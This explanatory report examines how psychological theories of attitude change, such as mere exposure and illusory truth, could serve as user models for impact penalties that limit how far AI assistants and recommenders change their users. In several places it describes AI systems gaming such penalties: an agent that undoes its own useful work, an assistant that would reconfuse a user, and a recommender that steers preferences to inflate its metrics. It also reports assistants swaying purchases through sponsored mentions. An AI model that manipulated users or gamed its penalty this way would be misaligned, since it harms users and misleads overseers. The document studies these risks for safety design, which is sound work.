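# Psychological theories of attitude change as building blocks for hand-built user models

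## Hand-built user models and what an impact penalty asks of them

A user model describes a person's state (what they like and believe) and how that state changes with what a computer system shows or tells them. Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, already use such models, and designers of conversational AI assistants need them too. In a hand-built user model, the designer writes the equations from theory. Social psychology is the natural source of that theory, since it has more than eighty years of research on how attitudes form and change. One use for the equations is in AI safety, where a designer who wants to penalize a system for changing its users needs a way to predict how large those changes would be.

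Suppose a woman plans her meals with an AI assistant every morning, and each time it mentions the same brand of coffee and adds that it is low in acid. On a 7-point scale of liking, she rates the brand 4.0 on the first day and 4.9 thirty days later. Part of that rise may have other causes, such as an advertisement or a friend who serves the coffee. If her rating would have reached 4.3 without the assistant's remarks, the assistant's share is 0.6 points, but nobody can observe what her rating would have been without them.

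Mentions of this kind can influence people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, so blind choice would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. With sponsored placement on a search page, people picked one 22.4% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. In all four chatbot versions, they picked sponsored products more often than chance would predict. *Straight to the Product* (2026) follows shoppers after an assistant has named a specific product. Within a day, 2.07% of such answers were followed by a visit to that product's page, compared with 0.02% in an earlier week. Someone who asks about coffee today is probably closer to buying coffee than she was last week, so her own plans could explain some of the gap. But visits to the named page rose about a hundredfold while visits to the store as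 a whole rose only 2.8-fold, and a general wish to shop is unlikely to explain why people visited that page in particular. Both studies measured behaviour, though, which is only a rough guide to what has changed in the person.

### Attitude, belief and preference

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, from negative to positive. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) follows the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken in treating evaluation as the core of the concept. A belief is how probable a person takes a claim to be. Outside evidence can settle at least some beliefs but few attitudes. For example, a laboratory can measure the acid in a cup of coffee but can't establish that the coffee is nice. A preference is a person's ranking or valuation of options. It is comparative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006),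 whereas a word like "good" can apply to a single item.

These come apart easily. If the woman's rating of the new coffee rises from 4.0 to 4.9 while her usual brand stays at 5.5, her attitude has changed and her ranking has not. If the usual brand changes its recipe and drops to 3.5, the new coffee moves to first place with no change in its own rating. Her belief can also shift a good deal and leave her evaluation nearly where it was. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, give an equation for this, which the psychologists William McGuire and Robert Wyer developed:

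$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(C \mid \neg A)$$

Let $A$ be "this coffee is low in acid" and $C$ be "this coffee is good for me". Suppose she gives $C$ a probability of 0.60 if $A$ is true and 0.50 if $A$ is false, because acid has never bothered her much. When the assistant raises her belief in $A$ from 0.5 to 0.8, her belief in $C$ rises from 0.55 to 0.58.

A yes-or-no question would miss most of this change in attitude. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), some people became more or less sure of a belief after reading an AI's answer but kept the same stance. Purchases are not a much better measure of attitudes. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) that found an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour, so attitudes account for roughly 27% of the variance in behaviour.

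Designers often write a preference as a vector, a list of weights on the features of an item. If a user gives strength of taste a weight of 2 and price a weight of −1, a coffee with strength 3 and price 2 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. Designers can use these scores to rank every item, including ones the user has never seen.

### The penalty and its baseline

An impact penalty subtracts a cost from an AI system's objective for changes that the system causes relative to a baseline, the course that events would have taken without it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it in essentially this form:

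$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the task reward specified by the designer, $b_t$ is the baseline state at that time, $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of distance. Much of the early work concerned physical side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. For the coffee drinker, the relevant part of the state is her attitude, and the simplest distance is |4.9 − 4.3| = 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty for a month of mentions is 0.3 units of reward. If the mentions add 0.4 units of task reward, the system makes them; if they add only 0.2, it gets more reward by leaving the brand out.

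The choice of baseline changes both the measured distance and the behaviour that the penalty rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. With the starting state as baseline, the distance in the coffee case becomes 0.9, which counts the friend's influence against the assistant too. Worse, the system can now reduce its penalty by stopping the user from changing for any reason. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent under this penalty takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person cannot eat it.

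The inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the system had done nothing from the beginning. It gives the intended 0.6, but it can lead the system to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back to reduce its penalty. An assistant that has just taught someone to read a mortgage contract would likewise gain by confusing them again. The stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. But it misses delayed effects unless the system simulates both futures from each action, which for a person means running a user model twice for every message.

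It is also unclear what doing nothing means in a conversation. Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction can be dangerous, as when a system stops steering a car on a highway. Silence in reply to a question about a drug dose is similar. A designer can substitute a harmless policy for inaction. A plain distance also ignores direction, so a user who drops a false belief counts as having moved as far as one who acquires it.

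Both terms inside the distance need a user model. The system has to choose its words before they have any effect, so the 4.9 is a forecast at that point. A survey on day thirty would measure the 4.9 but not the 4.3, because the 4.3 describes a month that never happens.

Experiments can estimate a baseline for a group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those assigned an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. Comparing the sycophantic group with the no-AI group gives the average effect of the whole experience, while comparing it with the neutral group gives the average effect of the sycophancy. Estimating one user's own baseline, or the effect of a policy that nobody has yet tried on people, still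 requires a model.

A designer can write that model from theory or learn it by fitting a flexible statistical model to records of past interactions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a learned model in a simulated test of such a penalty, arguing that it assumes less. But a learned model needs plenty of data, from policies varied enough to resemble the new one. The records also contain clicks rather than preferences, so the designer must still assume how preferences produce clicks. A hand-built model needs less data, and anyone can see from its equations why it predicts what it does. Its main risk is that those equations are wrong. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), for instance, each simulated user's values move towards the assistant's stored estimate of them, at a rate that depends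 on how likely the person is to use the assistant, how susceptible they are and how closely the assistant's behaviour fits its estimate. These are reasonable factors to include, but only experiments can show whether real people's values move at that rate. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), who turned three classic psychological effects into equations in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, say that their models need empirical validation before anyone applies them to a real system.

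### What a theory has to supply

An impact penalty can use a theory of persuasion only if the theory supplies a state variable, an update rule, a parameter with its error, a time course and a stated domain. The claim that "people come to like what is familiar" may be true, but a penalty can't use it because it specifies no quantity, rate or limit.

The state variable is the measurable quantity that changes, and choosing it is a substantive decision. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. A rating of coffee is close to a short-term want, so a penalty on changes in such ratings would not apply to a system that left them alone but changed what sort of person the user wants to be.

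The update rule gives the next state from the present state and the latest input. A minimal one for the coffee case is

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + k\,m_t + e_t$$

where $a_t$ is her attitude on day $t$, $m_t$ is 1 if the assistant mentions the brand that day and 0 if it does not, $k$ is the effect of one mention, and $e_t$ collects every other influence. With $k = 0.02$, thirty mentions add 0.6 points. If the other influences add up to 0.3, she ends at 4.9. Setting every $m_t$ to zero gives the baseline of 4.3. In the difference between the two runs $e_t$ cancels out, so the distance is just $30k$, provided that the mentions do not also change what else she sees and does.

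The penalty depends on $k$, so any estimate of $k$ needs an error range. If the experiments can only place $k$ between 0 and 0.04, the distance lies between 0 and 1.2 points and the penalty, at $\lambda = 0.5$, between 0 and 0.6. If the mentions earn a reward of 0.4, the evidence does not determine whether the system should make them.

The time course describes how long an effect lasts. If a fraction $\rho$ of each mention's effect survives to the next day, the distance just after the last of $n$ daily mentions is

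$$k\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{\,n-1}) = k\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,n}}{1-\rho}$$

With $k = 0.02$ and thirty mentions, an effect that never fades gives 0.60 points, one that halves every two weeks gives 0.32, and one that halves every two days gives 0.07. The same immediate effect can therefore support penalties that differ by a factor of nearly nine. Few experiments measure the rate of fading well. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) questioned 47 young adults again after 14 to 16 days and found that the effects had not vanished, but it does not show what happens over months or years.

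A theory's domain is the range of people, topics and settings for which its parameter holds. That experiment concerns moral judgments, and its participants had a mean age of about 23. Its results therefore cannot determine the value of $k$ for a middle-aged woman and a brand of coffee, though they may well be relevant to persuasion by chatbots in general.

### The statistical vocabulary

Persuasion experiments usually report an effect size rather than a parameter like $k$. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the mean responses in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. If people who read a message about the coffee rate it 4.6 on average, people who read nothing rate it 4.3, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then $d$ = 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. The variant $g$ corrects for small samples. With ten people in each group, the correction reduces 0.20 to 0.19. Labels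 such as "small" and "medium" are conventions. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* includes one set of cut-offs, in which effects from 0.15 to 0.40 are small and those from 0.40 to 0.75 are medium. To express a penalty in scale points, the designer has to multiply $d$ by the standard deviation.

A confidence interval shows how precisely an average has been estimated. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval around $d$ = 0.2 runs from about 0.00 to 0.40, and with 800 in each it runs from 0.10 to 0.30. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons, with 17,422 participants, between human persuaders and large language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. It found a difference of $g$ = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This estimates the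 gap between two persuaders fairly precisely, but an impact penalty depends on the gap between a persuader and no persuader, which the result doesn't provide because the two persuaders could be equally weak or equally strong.

Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect across studies, beyond sampling error, and $\tau$ is its standard deviation. If the average effect is 0.20 and $\tau$ is 0.15, true effects of 0.05 and 0.35 are both unremarkable. Many papers instead report $I^2$, the share of the observed variance that is real. Hölbling and colleagues report an $I^2$ of 76%. But Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* that $I^2$ doesn't measure how widely the true effects range, since 76% of a small variance is still small.

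The range comes from the prediction interval, which covers the true effect to expect in a new, comparable setting. With $K$ studies, an estimated average $\hat\mu$ and its standard error $SE$, Siemens and colleagues compute the 95% interval as

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-1,\,0.975}\,\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where $t_{K-1,\,0.975}$ is a multiplier slightly above 2 for twenty studies. Take twenty studies with an average of 0.20, a standard error of 0.03 and $\tau$ = 0.15. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26 and looks reassuring. The prediction interval runs from −0.12 to 0.52, so in some settings the message would backfire. Siemens and colleagues show the same thing with 22 trials of exercise for heart patients, on a quality-of-life scale where lower is better. The average change was −7.39 points, with a confidence interval from −10.30 to −4.47 and a prediction interval from −19.95 to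 5.18. A designer who deploys an assistant is entering a new setting, so the wider interval is the one that matters, and even that assumes the new setting resembles the old ones.

Any distortion in the underlying studies carries over to all these figures. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are published more often than others. Suppose the true effect is 0.10, every study has a standard error of 0.10, and journals publish only significantly positive results. About one study in six would be published, and the published estimates would average 0.25, two and a half times the true effect. Statistical checks for this bias can disagree. Hölbling and colleagues tested for a link between a study's size and its result and found one ($p$ = .018), which can indicate publication bias. They also estimated how many studies were missing and found none. They judged the risk of bias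 low, though twelve estimates are few for either check.

Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before they see the data. A team that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one significant result even when there are no real effects, and without a public plan it can report only that result. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a preregistered experiment with 25,982 US adults. The experiment measured impact with the kind of comparison a penalty can use, subtracting average agreement in a control group that saw no message from average agreement after a message.

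In a multi-site replication, many laboratories run the same procedure and report whatever they find. Suppose one laboratory with 50 people in each group has published $d$ = 0.50, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.89. Twenty laboratories of the same size then repeat the study and find an average of 0.10. If the effect does not vary between them, the interval is now 0.01 to 0.19, and the original estimate was probably several times too large. If their results vary more than chance allows, the cause is probably differences in the people or places, since the materials were the same. But if every laboratory shows one message for a minute, the replication cannot establish what a month of daily conversation would do.

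## Mere exposure and other rules for how tastes change

The coffee drinker's rating might rise simply because she has come across the brand thirty times. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. "Mere" exposure means that the person only has to perceive the thing, without learning anything about it or getting any reward from it. If the hypothesis holds, $k$ in the coffee equation is above zero even when the assistant only names the brand, and a penalty on changes in taste has to count every appearance of every item.

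### Liking without new information

Zajonc tested the idea on things his participants had never seen before. In his first experiment, 72 people saw nonsense words for about two seconds each and pronounced them aloud. Each word appeared 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess each one's meaning on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Across participants, each word appeared at every frequency, so the sound of particular words can't explain the gap. The results were similar when people silently looked at Chinese-like characters (2.67 against 3.78) and when they rated how much they might like the men in yearbook photographs (2.79 against 3.61).

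Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from 1 showing to 2 raised them about as much as going from 10 to 20. This would explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which their participants had already encountered thousands of times. It also suggests that an assistant's mentions of a brand would matter most when the brand is new to the user. Zajonc attributed the effect to people's wariness of anything new, which fades when nothing bad happens.

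People like familiar things for other reasons too. In *BRAND*, a database of ratings of brands and logos, brand familiarity and liking correlate at 0.73, but good products sell well and so become familiar. Zajonc saw the same difficulty in his own figures on flowers, since people might like roses because so many grow around them, or gardeners might grow roses because people like them. Assigning the number of showings at random removes this problem only if a showing gives people no information about quality, and tasting a food clearly does give them some. In *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*, the 22 adults in the mere-exposure group rated the flavour of the test food 5.00 out of 10 at the start and 6.27 at the end. They may have grown used to the flavour or discovered that they enjoyed it.

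The coffee case is mixed in the same way. "Low in acid" is a claim about the product, and the woman may like the brand better because she believes the claim. Hearing the claim repeatedly may also make it seem truer, which is a change in belief. Mere exposure covers only the effect that would remain if the assistant named the brand and said nothing else about it. A designer could reasonably want to penalize that effect while leaving the user free to learn that a coffee is good.

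### Three effects as update rules

Curmei and colleagues set out a method for turning such effects into user models. The designer names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, writes it as an equation, derives predictions from the equation by proof or simulation, and tests them on data from a working recommender. They carried out only the first three steps, but the third can still rule out some models. They reject one earlier model because repeated recommendation increases a user's interest in an item without limit, and they also question the psychological basis of the dynamics that Carroll and colleagues used.

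In all their models the user's preference vector $x_t$ and an item's feature vector $v$ give a rating in the same way as the earlier coffee score, plus some noise. The mere-exposure rule moves the preference vector a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards whatever item the system shows:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,(v_t - x_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the system shows one item repeatedly. Each showing closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so after $n$ showings a fraction $0.9^n$ of the original distance is left. That is 90% after one showing, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty.

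The rule can also lower a user's ratings of items she hasn't been shown, which Zajonc's hypothesis doesn't predict. Suppose the first number in a user's vector is her taste for coffee and the second her taste for jazz, and she starts at (0, 1), indifferent to coffee and fond of jazz. After ten showings of a coffee item at (1, 0), she is at (0.65, 0.35). Her rating of the coffee item has risen from 0 to 0.65, as intended, but her rating of a jazz item has fallen from 1 to 0.35 because the rule moves the whole vector. An impact penalty based on straight-line distance would count 0.92 units of change, but Zajonc's hypothesis accounts for only the 0.65 rise in her coffee rating.

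Curmei and colleagues simulated the rule with 1,000 random items and several kinds of recommender. A recommender that always shows the same item moves the user's tastes all the way to that item, and so does a "greedy" one that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. Random recommendations leave her tastes near zero, so she has no strong preferences. A softmax recommender favours items with high predicted ratings but sometimes picks others. With this recommender, her tastes keep changing while her ratings stay fairly constant, because her preferences follow the recommendations.

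Their second rule comes from operant conditioning, the tendency to repeat actions that brought a reward and avoid those that brought something unpleasant. In the model, the reward is content that turns out better than the user expected:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - x_t\big), \qquad s_t = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the current rating, $\bar r_t$ is an average of past ratings that gives recent ones more weight, and $s_t$ is the surprise. A good surprise moves the user towards the item, and a bad one moves her towards its opposite, $-v_t$. Curmei and colleagues printed the formula with the past average minus the current rating, which would make a pleasant surprise drive the user away. The equation here uses the current rating minus the past average, which matches their verbal description and their account of the simulations.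 The arctangent also ranges from about $-1.57$ to $1.57$, rather than from $-1$ to $1$ as they intended, so the equation here multiplies it by $2/\pi$.

Bad surprises have a larger effect than good ones under this rule. Suppose a user is at 0.8 on the coffee dimension, the item is at 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.1. A rating one point above expectation gives a surprise of 0.5, which moves her 5% of the way to the item, from 0.8 to 0.81. A rating one point below expectation moves her 5% of the way towards −1, to 0.71, which is nine times as far. In the simulations with a greedy recommender, this produces a cycle of enthusiasm and boredom. The user likes an item, gets more of it and likes it more, until her expectations catch up with her ratings. Then a small random disappointment starts a slide. Her ratings drop faster than her expectations, so each showing disappoints her again, and she ends up with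 almost no preferences until some other kind of item happens to please her. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence in psychology for such cycles. They also point out that conditioning is a theory of behaviour, so applying it to preferences is an extra assumption.

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a change. Their rule for it is a steady drift towards a fixed baseline preference $\bar x$:

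$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\,(\bar x - x_t)$$

This equation doesn't depend on what the system shows, so on its own it returns every user to her baseline under any recommender. With $\gamma$ = 0.01, the value used in the simulations, half of any change is gone after about 69 steps. Adding it to either of the other rules kept the user nearer her starting tastes but didn't stop the wandering or the cycles.

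The equation fits some of the evidence for adaptation poorly. Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and their enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. A drift that ignores what the system shows can't represent people tiring of something while they are exposed to it, and the mere-exposure rule would normally predict that their enjoyment would rise.

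### Higher ratings and more variety from steering tastes

One simulation result matters for penalties whatever the true size of these effects. Designers often judge a recommender by engagement and diversity, measured here by the average rating and by how evenly the user's consumption spreads over the items. Curmei and colleagues show that a softmax recommender gives the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed, but they found another recommender that scores higher on both when tastes follow the mere-exposure rule.

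This policy works like softmax, except that it recommends only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's preferences has just moved. Each recommendation pushes her preferences a little further the same way, and in the two-dimensional simulation they move around the space in a circle. She rates items highly because the system has brought her preferences close to each item by the time she gets it. Her consumption is diverse because her preferences pass through every region. For a user whose preferences never change, the policy does worse than softmax.

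Someone who looked only at the two metrics would prefer this recommender, although it gets its results by deliberately changing people's preferences. An impact penalty could detect this change, since a baseline of ordinary recommendations would leave the user with different preferences. But $\gamma$ would directly determine the size of the penalty, and its value of 0.1 in the simulations is an assumption.

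### How large the effect is

Published experiments imply very different values for the effect of repeated exposure. In Zajonc's work, 25 showings added about one point on a seven-point scale. Curmei and colleagues cite a study of imaginary products in which each further showing of a product's proportions added 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but only 0.03 when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. If those gains added up, ten showings would add 2 points, or 0.3 if they drew attention to the unfamiliarity.

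Larger and more recent experiments found an even smaller effect. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website for three experiments. Participants saw nonsense words (including "lokanta", one of Zajonc's own) or invented food brands up to twelve times, then rated their liking on a nine-point scale. They preferred the item they had seen more often by 0.13 points in the first two experiments and by 0.09 points in the third, which was preregistered. These differences were 0.07 and 0.05 times their standard deviation across participants. Zajonc's effect was about 17% of the rating scale, while this one is between 1% and 2%. The comparison is rough because Zajonc used twice as many showings and, in two of his experiments, asked people to judge a word's meaning rather than their liking for it, but those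 differences are unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

Researchers also disagree about when the effect appears. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) cites a 1989 meta-analysis by the psychologist Robert Bornstein, which concluded that the effect weakens when people clearly recognize what they have seen before. But Van Dessel and colleagues found reliable gains in liking only among people who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often. Kirby's own experiments suggest that mental effort matters more than the number of showings. In one, 352 students saw eight letters nine times each but had to keep four in mind to do the task. Afterwards they preferred those four, with $d$ = 0.34 when they chose between letters and 0.84 on a test based on reaction times. If mental effort does matter more, a brand that a user has to remember for a shopping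 list would gain more liking than one she scrolls past, and a rule with a single $\gamma$ for every showing can't capture that difference.

The mere exposure effect has failed to replicate with faces, which were among Zajonc's original materials. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces varying numbers of times and then rated 48 faces for liking. All four experiments gave substantial evidence against an effect of repetition. Participants did prefer younger faces, so the ratings could detect at least some differences in liking. Chow's team suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference*, people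 who had just meditated preferred faces they had already seen, but the control group did not (4.27 for seen faces, 4.30 for new ones). *The uncanny valley of familiarly unfamiliar voices* reports difficulties in replicating the effect with voices.

*Headlines win elections*, by Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, reports the strongest recent evidence for mere exposure. In four preregistered experiments, people paged through 40 issues of an invented newspaper to follow some share prices. The headlines, which were irrelevant to that task, mentioned one of two politicians, Smith or Jones, far more often than the other. Participants then voted in a mock election. When good and bad news were balanced, 63.2% chose the more frequent name in one experiment and 69.2% in another. The share was 81.8% with mildly positive news and 41.6% with clearly negative news, though the latter was not distinguishable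 from an even split.

These are large effects, but the voters knew nothing else about the candidates and had to choose one, so even a slight preference could decide the vote. The effects may also have come from a belief about the frequent candidate rather than from liking. Participants rated that candidate as more active and more assertive, and the difference in rated activity helped to predict their votes. They may have inferred that a politician who is always in the news gets things done. Pfister and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which people who followed a real politician on Twitter for a month came to feel warmer towards the politician but did not change their votes.

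Two registered reports from 2025 tested related effects. In a registered report, a journal accepts the study plan before the researchers collect data. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, replicated an earlier finding that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it repeatedly. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) found that people expect to like someone more as they learn more about them, but that the number of traits they had learned was almost unrelated to how much they liked the person (correlations between −0.05 and 0.06). Neither report measures how much repetition alone adds to liking for a product or a song, which is the value needed for $\gamma$.

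### Where the rule has the wrong shape

The equation also makes wrong predictions about who changes and when, which a better estimate of $\gamma$ would not fix. For example, the rule moves a user by a fraction of her distance from the item, so it predicts the biggest gains for the things she likes least. If an item has a maximum rating of 1 under the rule and $\gamma$ is 0.1, a single showing adds 0.20 to a rating of −1, 0.10 to a rating of 0 and 0.01 to a rating of 0.9. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant, but not unpleasant ones. Very pleasant smells did not change either, which is consistent with the rule. The result for negative headlines fits the same pattern, though there the news itself gave people a reason to dislike the candidate.

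The rule moves the user towards an item's features, so it predicts that she will also come to like other items that share them. The evidence for this is mixed. Kirby cites work in which repetition increased people's liking for similar things they had never seen. In *Changing the Tune*, however, the more often listeners had heard music expressing one emotion (up to eight times), the less they liked music expressing that emotion. Their liking for music with a contrasting emotion showed no such trend.

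The rule does better than might be expected on one point. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repetition works by making an item stand out from the others around it. If they are right, liking depends on how often an item appears relative to those others. They compared older experiments in which people saw Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking for those characters averaged 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different studies, so something else could explain the drop. But when Mrkva and Van Boven varied relative and absolute frequency separately in a new experiment, relative frequency increased liking and absolute frequency had no significant effect.

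The mere-exposure rule behaves in much the same way. Suppose a user starts at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the system shows unrelated items in random order. An item that takes up 9 of 12 showings ends with an expected rating of about 0.54, while one that takes up 9 of 90 ends at 0.10, because the other showings move her tastes toward other items. This match comes from the same side effect that made the jazz fan lose her taste for jazz. The salience account differs on disliked items, though, because under it standing out also makes evaluations more extreme, which works against the extra liking when the user already dislikes the item.

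The most serious problem for a penalty arises after many showings. Zajonc asked whether attitudes turn negative beyond some number of repetitions. In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) meta-analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that, on average, liking rose with repetition and then fell. Drawing on that analysis, Pfister and colleagues estimated that gains are reliable at around ten showings and may reverse at thirty or more for some kinds of material. But voters in their own study still favoured the more frequent name after about forty headlines, so the turning point varies.

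Montoya and colleagues found the curve for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* tested the idea that simple music grows dull with repetition while complex music improves, and found that liking rose for both. The timing of the ratings also seems to matter. The curve appeared in studies where people gave their ratings after seeing everything. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, liking tends to decline steadily when people rate at every showing and to rise when they rate only at the end. An assistant that repeatedly asks its user how she feels about a brand might therefore measure a different effect from the one it has when it doesn't ask.

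The mere-exposure rule can't produce a rise followed by a fall when the system repeats one item. If $r_0$ is the expected rating at the start and $M$ is the rating that the user would give if her preferences matched the item exactly, the expected rating after $n$ showings satisfies

$$r_n - M = (1-\gamma)^n\,(r_0 - M)$$

The gap to $M$ shrinks at every step and never changes sign, so a rating that starts below $M$ keeps rising, by smaller and smaller amounts. Adding hedonic adaptation only moves the end point. With $\gamma$ = 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for adaptation, a user who starts at her baseline settles 91% of the way to the item. The conditioning rule can lower a rating, but only through a disappointment, and it then predicts cycles that nobody has observed.

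The mistake might not show in early data. Suppose the true effect of $n$ mentions on the coffee drinker's rating is $0.04n - 0.001n^2$ points, and a designer fits the approach rule to the change in that rating after ten mentions, keeping $\gamma$ at 0.1.

| Mentions | Change predicted by the approach rule | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
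| 60 | 0.46 | −1.20 |

Up to twenty mentions, the two never differ by more than 0.015 points, which no realistic experiment would detect. After that, each further mention lowers her opinion of the brand while the rule predicts a slight improvement. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the system pays a penalty of 0.23 at forty mentions, when her attitude is back where it started. At sixty it still pays 0.23, when the correct charge is 0.60 and the change is in the other direction. (The parabola is only an illustration, and nobody should trust it far beyond the data either, since it falls without limit.)

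Putting the correct curve into the penalty creates a different problem. After twenty mentions the penalty is 0.20, and the system can reduce it to zero by making twenty more, which tire the user of the brand until she likes it no better than she did before the first mention. The system would be undoing its own effect, like the agent that saves the vase and then puts it back on the belt. To avoid this, the designer would have to penalize boredom separately. *Visual exploration in adults* describes a two-factor theory that would allow this, in which repetition makes a thing less threatening and easier to process but also more boring. A user model based on that theory needs two state variables and the rate at which boredom fades between showings. That rate matters a great deal for an assistant that mentions a brand once a day, whereas laboratory studies often fit all their showings into one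 session.

A designer can be fairly confident that, for perhaps the first ten showings, repeatedly showing a user an unfamiliar item they feel neutral about does not reduce liking on average. The effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a point or more on a seven-point scale. Beyond about thirty showings, current evidence does not settle whether the average effect is positive or negative.

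## Repetition and perceived truth

The assistant in the coffee example repeats a claim as well as a brand name. People tend to judge a claim truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It is called illusory because repetition alone adds no evidence, though the effect occurs with true claims as well as false ones. Since it changes belief rather than liking, a user model needs a separate state variable and update rule for it.

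### The standard experiment and two explanations

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) trace the finding to a 1977 experiment in which people attended three sessions and rated the truth of trivia statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". They gave repeated statements higher truth ratings from one session to the next, whether or not the statements were true.

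Most experiments since then have had two phases. In the exposure phase, people read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia that few of them would know. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of repeated and new statements. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones. Researchers usually vary which statements are repeated across participants, so the difference can't arise because some statements are more believable than others.

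The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A statement is easier to process the second time. Because ease and truth tend to go together in everyday life, people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when the ease comes only from an earlier reading. Other sources of ease have a similar effect. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, cite an experiment in which people were more likely to accept statements printed in a colour that stood out well from the background. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects* describes response-time analyses suggesting that repetition makes a statement easier to perceive, biases people towards answering "true" and speeds up the build-up of information supporting that answer.

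Referential theory holds that people judge a statement's truth by how many of its concepts they have in memory and how coherently those concepts are linked. Someone who reads that the Red Baron was a German fighter pilot forms or strengthens a link between the two concepts, so the statement fits better with what they have in memory the next time they see it. The two explanations are compatible, since a well-linked statement is also easier to process. But referential theory adds that the meaning has to stay the same, so repeating the same words in contradictory statements should not make any of them seem truer.

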